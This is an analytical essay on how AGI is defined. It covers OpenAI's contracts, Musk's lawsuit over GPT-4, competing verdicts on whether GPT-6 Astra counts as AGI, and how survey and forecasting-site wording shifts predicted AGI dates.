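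OpenAI's contract with Amazon may also tie billions of dollars to a definition of AGI. In February 2026, Reuters reported on Amazon's plan to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. According to The Information, $35 billion of this would depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching an AGI milestone, though the terms were still under negotiation and Reuters could not verify the report. GeekWire later found in the companies' filings that either a public offering or a "Mandatory Funding Event" can oblige Amazon to buy its remaining shares. The definition of that event is blacked out, so outsiders can't tell whether it refers to AGI.

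By the time OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, what it owed Microsoft no longer depended on whether its models counted as AGI. OpenAI had also begun to give the term less prominence elsewhere. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles Altman published in April put less weight on a future AGI than the 2018 charter had.

### Musk asks a court about GPT-4

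Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left in 2018, sued the company and Altman in a California state court on 29 February 2024, arguing that they had broken a founding agreement to develop AGI for humanity's benefit and not for profit. Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI, and Musk claimed that Microsoft had no right to GPT-4 because the model was "an AGI algorithm". SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged breach of contract* (2024) reported that he asked the court to determine whether GPT-4 was AGI.

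His evidence was mostly exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on a verbal reasoning test for graduate school, and had scored 77% on an advanced exam for sommeliers. He also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an early "yet still incomplete" version of an AGI.

The strength of the case depended on the definition of AGI. Early in the complaint, Musk describes it as "a machine having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human". Exam results in law, vocabulary and wine are relevant to that description. They are weak evidence that GPT-4 met the charter's definition, because passing the bar exam does not show that a model can do a lawyer's work, and GPT-4 was not a highly autonomous system that outperformed people at most jobs. It is doubtful that GPT-4 met even Musk's broader description,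 since Hendrycks and colleagues later scored it at 27%.

By Musk's own account of the licence, OpenAI's board determined when the company had reached AGI, so a court would need a reason to decide in the board's place. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, he returned within days and most of the directors left. Musk alleged, as grounds for the court to step in, that Altman had chosen their replacements with Microsoft's blessing and that they lacked the expertise and independence to judge. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, would have lost its licence if the board had decided that OpenAI had reached AGI, so the concern about independence was reasonable whether or not the allegation was true.

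OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" (Fortune, 2024). Musk moved the case to a federal court later that year. The trial, held in Oakland in the spring of 2026, centred on whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. The Information called AGI the elephant in the courtroom, since it was part of the mission that OpenAI had allegedly betrayed but hardly anyone discussed it directly. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI.

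On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it at once (SiliconANGLE, *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit (The Decoder, 2026). Mitchell had written in 2024, when the suit was new, that lawsuits would not settle what AGI means. This one ended without a ruling on GPT-4, three weeks after Microsoft's licence had stopped depending on what counts as AGI.

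## One system, many verdicts: the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, less than four months after Musk's case ended without a ruling on GPT-4. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the arrival of AGI to this model. Three days later the head of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train it, said that AGI had arrived. Neither man defined the term. Astra meets some of the definitions discussed so far and fails others. For several, nobody has published the test needed to decide.

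### What Brockman, Altman and Huang said

Brockman ended the launch press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. He was vaguer before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said the model that crosses "most people's AGI threshold" might be Astra, the one before it or the one after. OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, and he accepted that this hadn't happened.

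When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, because the clause with Microsoft was gone, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes the exchange from The New Stack and concludes that AGI is now a marketing term. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

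Altman had still used the term about a week before the briefing, when he told *TIME* that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would be willing to call AGI by the end of 2026, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). At about the same time, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had come 80% of the way. Three leaders of one company gave three answers within ten days. They may have agreed about what Astra could do, but Chen's 80% means little without a definition of AGI.

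Jensen Huang of Nvidia was less guarded, writing on X on Sunday 6 September that "AGI has arrived." He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more of his company's chips. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He did, which is a good reason to check the claim but doesn't make it false. A bigger problem is that Huang had already announced AGI in March, as Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026) reported, so by his own account Astra can't have brought it about. In March he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

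### Tests passed, failed and never taken

The AGI Society, the research association that runs the field's annual conference, responded on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so it compared Astra with the tests researchers had proposed since 1950.

Astra had taken only some of the tests. Its best result was on ARC-AGI-3, where it learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the human baseline on nearly every level. For Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, the Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. A machine passes the Lovelace Test by creating something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it.

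Several tests on the list require more than answers on a screen. In the coffee test, associated with Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to walk into an unfamiliar home and make coffee. Astra has no body, so it could not take this test without a robot to control. The robot student test requires a machine to take university classes and earn a degree as a human student would. Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the share of human jobs that a machine can do.

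The Society also included ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had drawn up for a bet at the end of 2024. Seven of them are things that capable people do:

- follow a new film, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions
- do the same for a novel
- write short biographies without made-up facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
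- write persuasive legal briefs that cite only real cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

The other three are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel, all with little or no human help. Marcus and Brundage would treat success on eight of the ten as strong evidence that a system's intelligence is general.

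Marcus wrote at the launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of the ten, and that he would like to see Astra try. A Physics Forums thread, *On Progress Toward AGI*, reproduces his remarks. An unsigned digest, 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*, reports that a few days later he credited Astra with one or two. The most likely candidates are the video game task, because of ARC-AGI-3, and the proof conversion task, because Astra had just converted a very difficult proof. Neither is certain, since the tasks cover almost any game and any proof, and even both would leave Astra far short of eight.

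Requiring eight tasks sets a very high bar for something called human-level. Only seven of them can be done without prize-winning work, so a person who could do all seven would still need a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel to pass. The list is a reasonable test of whether machines can do what the most gifted people do, but nearly everyone would fail it, which makes it a poor test of whether a machine is as general as an ordinary person.

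### Most economically valuable work

Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must outperform people at "most economically valuable work". The company's test for this, GDPval, measures performance on real tasks from many occupations. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out that the launch materials gave no GDPval score for Astra. EconoTimes (2026) also reported this on 28 October.

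The scores OpenAI did publish are uneven. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model more than doubled its predecessor's score on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, from 18.1% to 41.4%. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, it barely improved, from 60.9 to 61.2, and scored well below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at 65.7. Anyone who used a general index like this one to argue that Astra is AGI would have to say the same of Claude Fable 5.1.

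The Remote Labor Index gives better evidence about paid work. It takes freelance projects that clients paid for, has an AI agent do them, and counts how often people judge the result at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives about 21% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.3% for Anthropic's own Fable 5.2. The table comes from a competitor, but Astra's true score would have to be more than double the reported one to change the verdict under the charter, because "most" means more than half. The index is also more lenient than the charter, since it counts ties as successes and leaves out physical work, which Astra can't do at all.

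Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on something closer to a job. It gave them tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against what it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, the November successor to the model that Brockman had launched, averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the main findings. An employer who could fix the rest might still be delighted with work graded at 65%, but one who wanted to hand over the whole task would conclude that all six models had failed.

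Reliability makes a similar difference. Huxiu reports that Astra can work independently for 12 hours at a 50% chance of success, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Figures like these usually follow a method developed by METR, an independent evaluator, which measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. A curve of that shape through Huxiu's two points gives about five minutes at 95% reliability. Two points are too few to trust the exact number, but it shows how much the result depends on the level of reliability required, which the charter doesn't specify. Even 80% is low for many jobs, because someone with an 80% chance of completing each of five independent tasks completes all five only about a third of the time.

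Reports on Astra's autonomy are more favourable. Huxiu describes a test in which OpenAI's models had to build a job-hunting website for a person changing careers. The previous model worked for 13 minutes and delivered a finished site without asking anything. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to move into. Astra is the less autonomous of the two if autonomy is measured by how long a model runs unattended, but most people would rather use it. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor with early access, found that it could work on one complex job for days. Huxiu and Marcus both caution that nearly all such favourable accounts come from people who received early access from OpenAI or do business with it.

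### Which model did the mathematics

Astra's results at freelance work were modest, but in the same week as the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous mathematical problem that no person had managed to solve. The problem, Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness, concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model, rather than Astra, found the proof. Astra formalised it, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step, and verified the result. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, an interview with Cheeky Pint (2026), Altman likewise discussed the proof as the work of internal experiments.

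Astra's own contributions were smaller. It helped improve results on the gaps between prime numbers, and it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with known answers. According to Huxiu, an internal version solved the ten open problems that OpenAI announced on 1 August, one of which had been unsolved since 1999. The most recent example is from December, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

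Most of this evidence doesn't bear on whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI. The internal models are better candidates if the question is whether OpenAI has built AGI at all, but outsiders can't test them on a thousand ordinary tasks to see which they fail. Proofs are weak evidence of how a model would do on those tasks, as winning at chess once was. Language models are far broader than a chess program, but the freelance results show that a company can have machines that settle century-old questions while its best product fails at four out of five paid projects.

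### What the objectors meant by AGI

Researchers who rejected the claim in September were mostly rejecting different versions of it. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is assuming a definition like Shane Legg's minimal AGI, under which a single failure at something people can typically do disqualifies the system. Walsh is probably right by that standard, and his prediction is easy to test, unlike most statements about AGI. But one such failure wouldn't matter under the charter's definition, which allows a system to fail at nearly half of all valuable work.

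Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, has been using Astra. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint doesn't count against human-level AGI, because a machine that could do only what Goertzel can do would still be remarkably general. The second complaint is about originality. Legg's "full AGI" and the last three tasks on Marcus and Brundage's list require it, but many people who have general intelligence never invent anything.

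Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet or use vast amounts of computing power on simple questions. Like Chollet and Wang, he emphasizes efficiency. ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether a system meets his standard, because it doesn't account for what a player learned beforehand. But Bach also expects the system to be more compact than a human being and to learn better from less reading, which, taken literally, would disqualify human beings.

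Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the question. She doesn't believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That is a good argument against Brockman, but it better supports the conclusion that nobody can say whether Astra is AGI than the conclusion that it isn't. Huxiu goes further and treats the disagreement itself as proof that Astra isn't AGI, since people would have stopped arguing if it were. That would follow only if everyone were using the same definition.

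Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived years before Astra. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser, arguing that predicting text requires knowledge of almost everything people write about. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. The first large language models were general but not very good, whereas a pocket calculator has superhuman ability in a narrow domain. On this view, Astra is a better AGI than those early models, and people who deny that it is AGI usually have superintelligence or consciousness in mind.

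The research company Forrester also called Astra AGI, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026). It judged that Astra met the definition of "competent AGI", the first of four stages, that Forrester had published 13 months earlier. The company deserves some credit for setting the standard before it saw the system. It would apply the same label to Claude Fable, so it doesn't treat Astra as a unique breakthrough.

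### The verdicts

The table shows the verdict each definition supports, based on the evidence available in early December 2026. "Probably" means that nobody has run the test, so the verdict is inferred from related results.

| Definition | Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: general in topics and tasks | Yes, as earlier models were | Their 2023 case, which Astra strengthens |
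| Chen and co-authors: enough breadth and depth | Yes, as earlier models were | Their case from February 2026 |
| Forrester: "competent AGI" | Yes | Forrester's own assessment |
| Turing's game | Probably | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025 |
| Genewein and colleagues: the median person at most cognitive tasks | Probably | Strong results in many fields, but no agreed list of tasks |
| Chollet: learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | Yes for short games, unknown for the rest | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning kept, 62.7% without |
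| Xu, following Wang: adapts with limited resources | Yes within a session | It works out new games, but the definition sets no level |
| Legg and Hutter: universal intelligence | No verdict possible | The scale has no mark for human level |
| Burnell and colleagues: ten faculties | No verdict possible | No published profile, and no pass mark |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: AGI Score of 100% | Probably not | No published score; memory is the likely obstacle |
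| Levels of AGI: "Competent" | Probably not | About 21% on the Remote Labor Index |
| Legg: minimal AGI | Probably not | One ordinary failure is enough |
| Gubrud: nearly any industrial or military job | No | Published tests cover software, not mines or aircraft |
| OpenAI's charter | No | About 21% on the Remote Labor Index |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | No | Two at most |
| Roli and colleagues: a system that maintains itself | No | They exclude every program on an ordinary computer |

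A system exactly at the "Competent" threshold, as good as the median professional, should match or beat professionals picked at random about half the time. Astra does so about a fifth of the time. Freelancers whom clients have chosen and paid are probably better than the median, so the comparison is somewhat harsh, and freelance projects are only one kind of cognitive task, but the gap is large. Astra would keep the label "Emerging AGI" that Google DeepMind's researchers gave ChatGPT in 2023, which shows how wide a range of ability one level covers.

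Astra's AGI Score could depend on memory, since Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for storing new memories and their definition requires full marks. OpenAI has since added an experimental feature to Codex, its programming tool, that lets Astra keep notes during a long job and search earlier parts of it. When Stratechery's interviewer asked whether AGI should mean a model that keeps learning, Brockman replied that it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories in its weights or on a scratchpad, as long as it learns and adapts to its user. The DeepMind researchers who proposed the ten faculties would largely agree, but Hendrycks and colleagues would probably count the notes as a workaround. Astra still falls short even by Brockman's standard, since Huxiu observes that the shorthand it invents for one game doesn't carry over to the next.

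The definitions under which Astra counts as AGI tend to require that a system can attempt almost anything and do much of it well. Those that exclude it require reliable work across a whole economy, success without a single ordinary failure, or being alive. Whether Astra qualifies depends more on the choice of definition than on its test scores, and a system could improve a great deal without changing its classification.

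Newer models have already replaced Astra as the best candidate, and the verdict they are most likely to change is the one under OpenAI's charter. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. A score above 50% would mean that a machine does most of the index's freelance projects at least as well as the people who were paid for them. The dispute would then be over whether those projects can represent "most economically valuable work", which the charter doesn't settle.

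## Forecasts: how the wording of the question moves the date

Forecasts of AGI depend on how it is defined, just as verdicts about Astra do, but people often remember only the year. In the spring of 2026, the median member of a panel of experts expected AGI in 2050. In October, the investor Nathan Benaich predicted "AGI 2027" in his annual *State of AI Report*. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligence, which is supposed to be harder to achieve than AGI, might arrive as soon as 2027.

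These forecasters were not all predicting the same thing. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that Benaich's report includes grades for its own predictions every year. Of last year's ten, two were graded right, five partly right and three wrong. But the report doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone will grade its latest prediction. The 23-year gap between Benaich's forecast and the panel's may reflect a disagreement about the future, a difference in wording, or both.

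### The same name for different questions

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people working in AI about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine able to do most professions "at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that only 29 of the respondents were leading experts, while 72 came from a conference on AGI, a field whose researchers may be inclined to expect it early.

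Later surveys kept the abbreviation HLMI but changed its definition. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has run a large survey four times since 2016, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In her surveys, HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition changes "most" to "every" and "at least as well" to "better", and adds the requirement that machines be cheaper. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey by another team, uses a third version, "every or almost every task humans are able to do currently". AI Impacts warns in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that this team reworded many of the original questions.

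Other forecasters ask about transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky defined in 2016 as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, notes that forecasters often turn this into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a different test from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent does a job without revealing what it is, and passes if the employer hires it. Under Mann's definition, AI is transformative once it can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

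The forecasting site Metaculus asks when a single system will pass a list of tests, instead of using a general description. It has an easier list for "weakly general" AI and a harder one for "general" AI.

| Question | What has to happen | Do people have to be using it? |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom: HLMI | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical person | No |
| AI Impacts: HLMI | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | No |
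| AI Impacts: full automation of labour | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | No |
| Metaculus: weakly general AI | One system passes four tests that most graduates would find easy | No |
| Metaculus: general AI | One system passes four harder tests, one of them with a robot | No |
| Karnofsky: transformative AI | The world changes as much as in the industrial revolution | Yes |

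### Every task or every occupation

The AI Impacts surveys give the clearest evidence of how wording affects forecasts, because they put two very similar questions to people from the same population. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences. No one answered every question; 1,714 people were asked about tasks (HLMI) and 774 about occupations (full automation of labour).

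Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half gave the years by which they thought the event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half estimated the chance of it happening within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and her co-authors fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance, in the 2022 survey |
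|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The two dates should nearly coincide, with full automation coming no later than HLMI. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation could be left. But the respondents put full automation 69 years after HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a similar gap in the 2016 survey, whose respondents expected HLMI in about 45 years and full automation in 122.

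Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but they offer several possibilities. One is that only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The averaged answers gave full automation only a 20% chance by 2051, compared with more than 50% for HLMI (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). For disruption to explain that gap, respondents would have to think it at least 60% likely by then, even if it ruled out automation entirely. They were less pessimistic elsewhere in the survey, where the median chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly permanent was 5 to 10%. A war or a ban on research could disrupt science without killing everyone, but 60% still seems too high.

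Another possibility is that "occupation" makes people think of physical work, such as plumbing. The survey contains some evidence against this. Before the question about full automation, it asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The largest group of answers was in computing and mathematics, followed by science, healthcare, management and the arts. Surgeons and nurses do physical work, but most of these jobs are largely mental.

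Naming that last occupation may have pushed the dates back. Respondents had also just estimated when machines could replace lorry drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Someone who has spent a few minutes on hard cases will probably give a later date for "all occupations" than someone who simply reads "every task". This is the most convincing explanation, but it leaves open which answer to trust, because thinking of examples may make people more careful or may fix their attention on the job that is hardest to automate.

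Respondents may also have answered as if they were asked about adoption, although both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues misread the question this way in a review that warns about definitions, so respondents could have too. They write that full automation of labour "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

The form of the question also mattered. People who named a year for each probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

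Adamczewski suggests treating tasks and occupations as two versions of one question and combining the answers, which gives a median of 2073. His practical reason is that a single figure would stop people from picking the date they prefer. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the survey, seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of these gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one gave both. But combining the answers hides the inconsistency without resolving it, and he accepts that a purist might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable".

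The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Its respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. An OpenAI model solved one of these, on the equations of fluid flow, less than three years later. Grace ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 she still described its results as "coming soon".

### What the experts of 2026 were asked

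The panel that gave 2050 is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. It includes AI scientists, economists and people from industry and policy, along with superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a system on sale to customers that

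- outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals, as they performed in 2025, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This definition is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's because it compares the machine with people near the top of each profession. In other ways it is easier to meet than the AI Impacts definition, because it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to fail at a tenth of the tasks and to cost more than a person.

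The question also asks when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, not when it will exist. The argument over Astra suggests that agreement could take a while. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. If it does, the experts' median date is 2050, and the date for a 75% chance is 2065. Someone who gave exactly these answers would therefore put the overall chance at 50% only in the late 2050s, rather than in 2050. The superforecasters' median date, also assuming that the panel agrees before 2100, was 2047.

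Even this careful question has two versions. A footnote on the same page summarises it as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. The best performer in a profession is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile, so a reader who saw only the footnote would picture a different event.

### How a forecasting site settles the matter

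Unlike survey answers, predictions on a forecasting site must eventually be judged right or wrong, so each question needs criteria that a stranger could check. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) lists four tests that a single system must pass. Ethan Mollick said in February 2026 that AI had passed all but one of them, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

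| What the system must do | Mollick's assessment | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test good enough for the Loebner Prize's silver award | GPT-4.5 did | It passed five-minute chats that were mostly small talk |
| Work out what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences (Winograd schemas) | GPT-3 did | None that matters now |
| Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam | GPT-4 did | The rules allow fewer than ten such exams in the training data |
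| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Not yet | – |

Mollick credits three different models, but the question requires one system to do everything. A newer model could surely handle the pronouns and the mathematics, but a model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams. A strict reading of the rule about SAT exams might disqualify every large language model for a reason that has little to do with intelligence.

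This probably explains why the median forecast moved only six weeks between autumn 2025 and July 2026, from 17 October 2027 to 3 September 2027, despite very rapid progress. Forecasters are now largely predicting whether somebody will run the remaining tests and how strictly the site will apply its rules.

The harder question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). According to a copy with the same title on Manifold, another forecasting site, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send pictures and sound and try to expose it as a machine. It must also do well on a wide range of exam questions, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and, when given a suitable robot body, assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

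The exam questions, which come from MMLU, are now a much weaker test of AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that MMLU scores rose from about 44% for GPT-3 in 2020 to more than 86% for several models in 2024, close to the estimated 90% for experts. The five-minute results are weak evidence of how a machine would do in a two-hour test with determined judges. The model car task requires good robotics, so a machine that could do every office job might still not count.

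Criteria like these can be too easy in some ways and too hard in others. The designers picked tasks that in 2020 seemed to need general intelligence, but a model may pass them without the other abilities that a person who passed would have. Sarma and colleagues argue that the need for checkable criteria makes the target narrower than most ideas of AGI, and so makes the dates earlier. The robot requirement shows that such criteria can also broaden the target and make the dates later. If a system met every criterion, Metaculus could close the question, but people who had never accepted the tests would have no reason to agree that it was AGI.

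### One forecaster, three dates

Suppose a forecaster, Rosa, believes machines can now do a fifth of all paid tasks as well as a typical worker. On her view, the odds that a randomly chosen task is one of these are 1 to 4, and she expects those odds to double every two years. She also thinks employers take ten years to hand over work once machines can do it.

If AGI means that machines can do half of all paid tasks, the odds must rise to 1 to 1. That takes two doublings, so Rosa's date is 2030. If it means that machines are actually doing half the work, she adds ten years and says 2040. If it means that machines can do every task, her forecast never reaches 100%, but she might accept 99.9%, or odds of 999 to 1. That takes about twelve doublings, so she says 2050.

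Another forecaster, Tom, agrees with Rosa about the present and about employers but expects the odds to double only every five years.

| Definition of AGI | Rosa | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do half of paid tasks | 2030 | 2036 |
| Machines are doing half of paid tasks | 2040 | 2046 |
| Machines can do 99.9% of paid tasks | 2050 | 2086 |

Rosa's dates cover 20 years although her beliefs never change. If a newspaper asked Tom about half of paid tasks and Rosa about all of them, it would report 2036 for him and 2050 for her, and readers would wrongly think that he expected faster progress. The date for "every" task depends especially heavily on how strictly the word is read, because the last few tasks take so long. Raising the requirement from 99.9% to 99.99% would delay Rosa's date by nearly seven years and Tom's by nearly seventeen.

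Real forecasts have a similar shape. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought that machines could already do 21.5% of paid human tasks, and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The group gave an even chance of reaching 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50. On these answers, the odds (the ratio of tasks machines can do to tasks they can't) double about every four years at first, but only about every seven years between 90% and 99%. Going from 90% to 99% takes 25 years, as long as it takes to reach 90% from the 2018 level.

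Sarma and colleagues are most concerned with the gap between Rosa's 2030 and 2040. They distinguish when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from when it spreads into ordinary use and from when it measurably affects society. AI researchers tend to forecast the capability and economists the effects. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

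The delay is uncertain. American factories took two to four decades to become much more productive after they began to adopt electricity. The delay could be shorter for AI, partly because a very capable system might speed up its own adoption. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but this is weaker evidence of a short delay than it seems, because starting to use a product is easier than reorganising a business around it.

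The definitions are also easy to mix up. The review describes the 69-year gap in the AI Impacts survey as the gap between full automation of labour and machines that do most professions as well as a typical human, but the second wording is Müller and Bostrom's, not AI Impacts'. The mistake makes the result look much less surprising than it was, since one would expect "most professions" to come long before "all occupations".

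### Smaller questions

Some forecasters now ask about events that are narrower than AGI but easier to recognise, such as when AI agents will complete tasks of a given length, which METR measures. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

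The panel also predicted how long the longest such task would be by the end of 2026. The figure was one and a half hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. Progress was running ahead of the forecast, and people could see this without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

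Others ask about the automation of AI research, because AI that improves AI could speed up everything else. The AI Futures Project forecasts an "automated coder", a system that could replace the people who write code at an AI company. Lee reports that one of the project's members, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected one in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a LEAP panel round on the same subject.

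Experts can disagree about what a measurement of AI's abilities implies, even when the measurement is clear. Some took such results to imply an economic transformation and others doubted it, so METR (2025) ran a small survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted how much progress would accelerate if AI reached various levels of skill at research.

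Specific questions can also contain vague words. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made ten predictions about tasks, including that AI would play *Pokémon* at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. Claude Opus 4.7 finished a *Pokémon* game in May, but took about 112,000 steps. Whether a typical ten-year-old plays better than that depends, again, on the comparison group. Its author scored the predictions in August with a good deal of help from two AI models.

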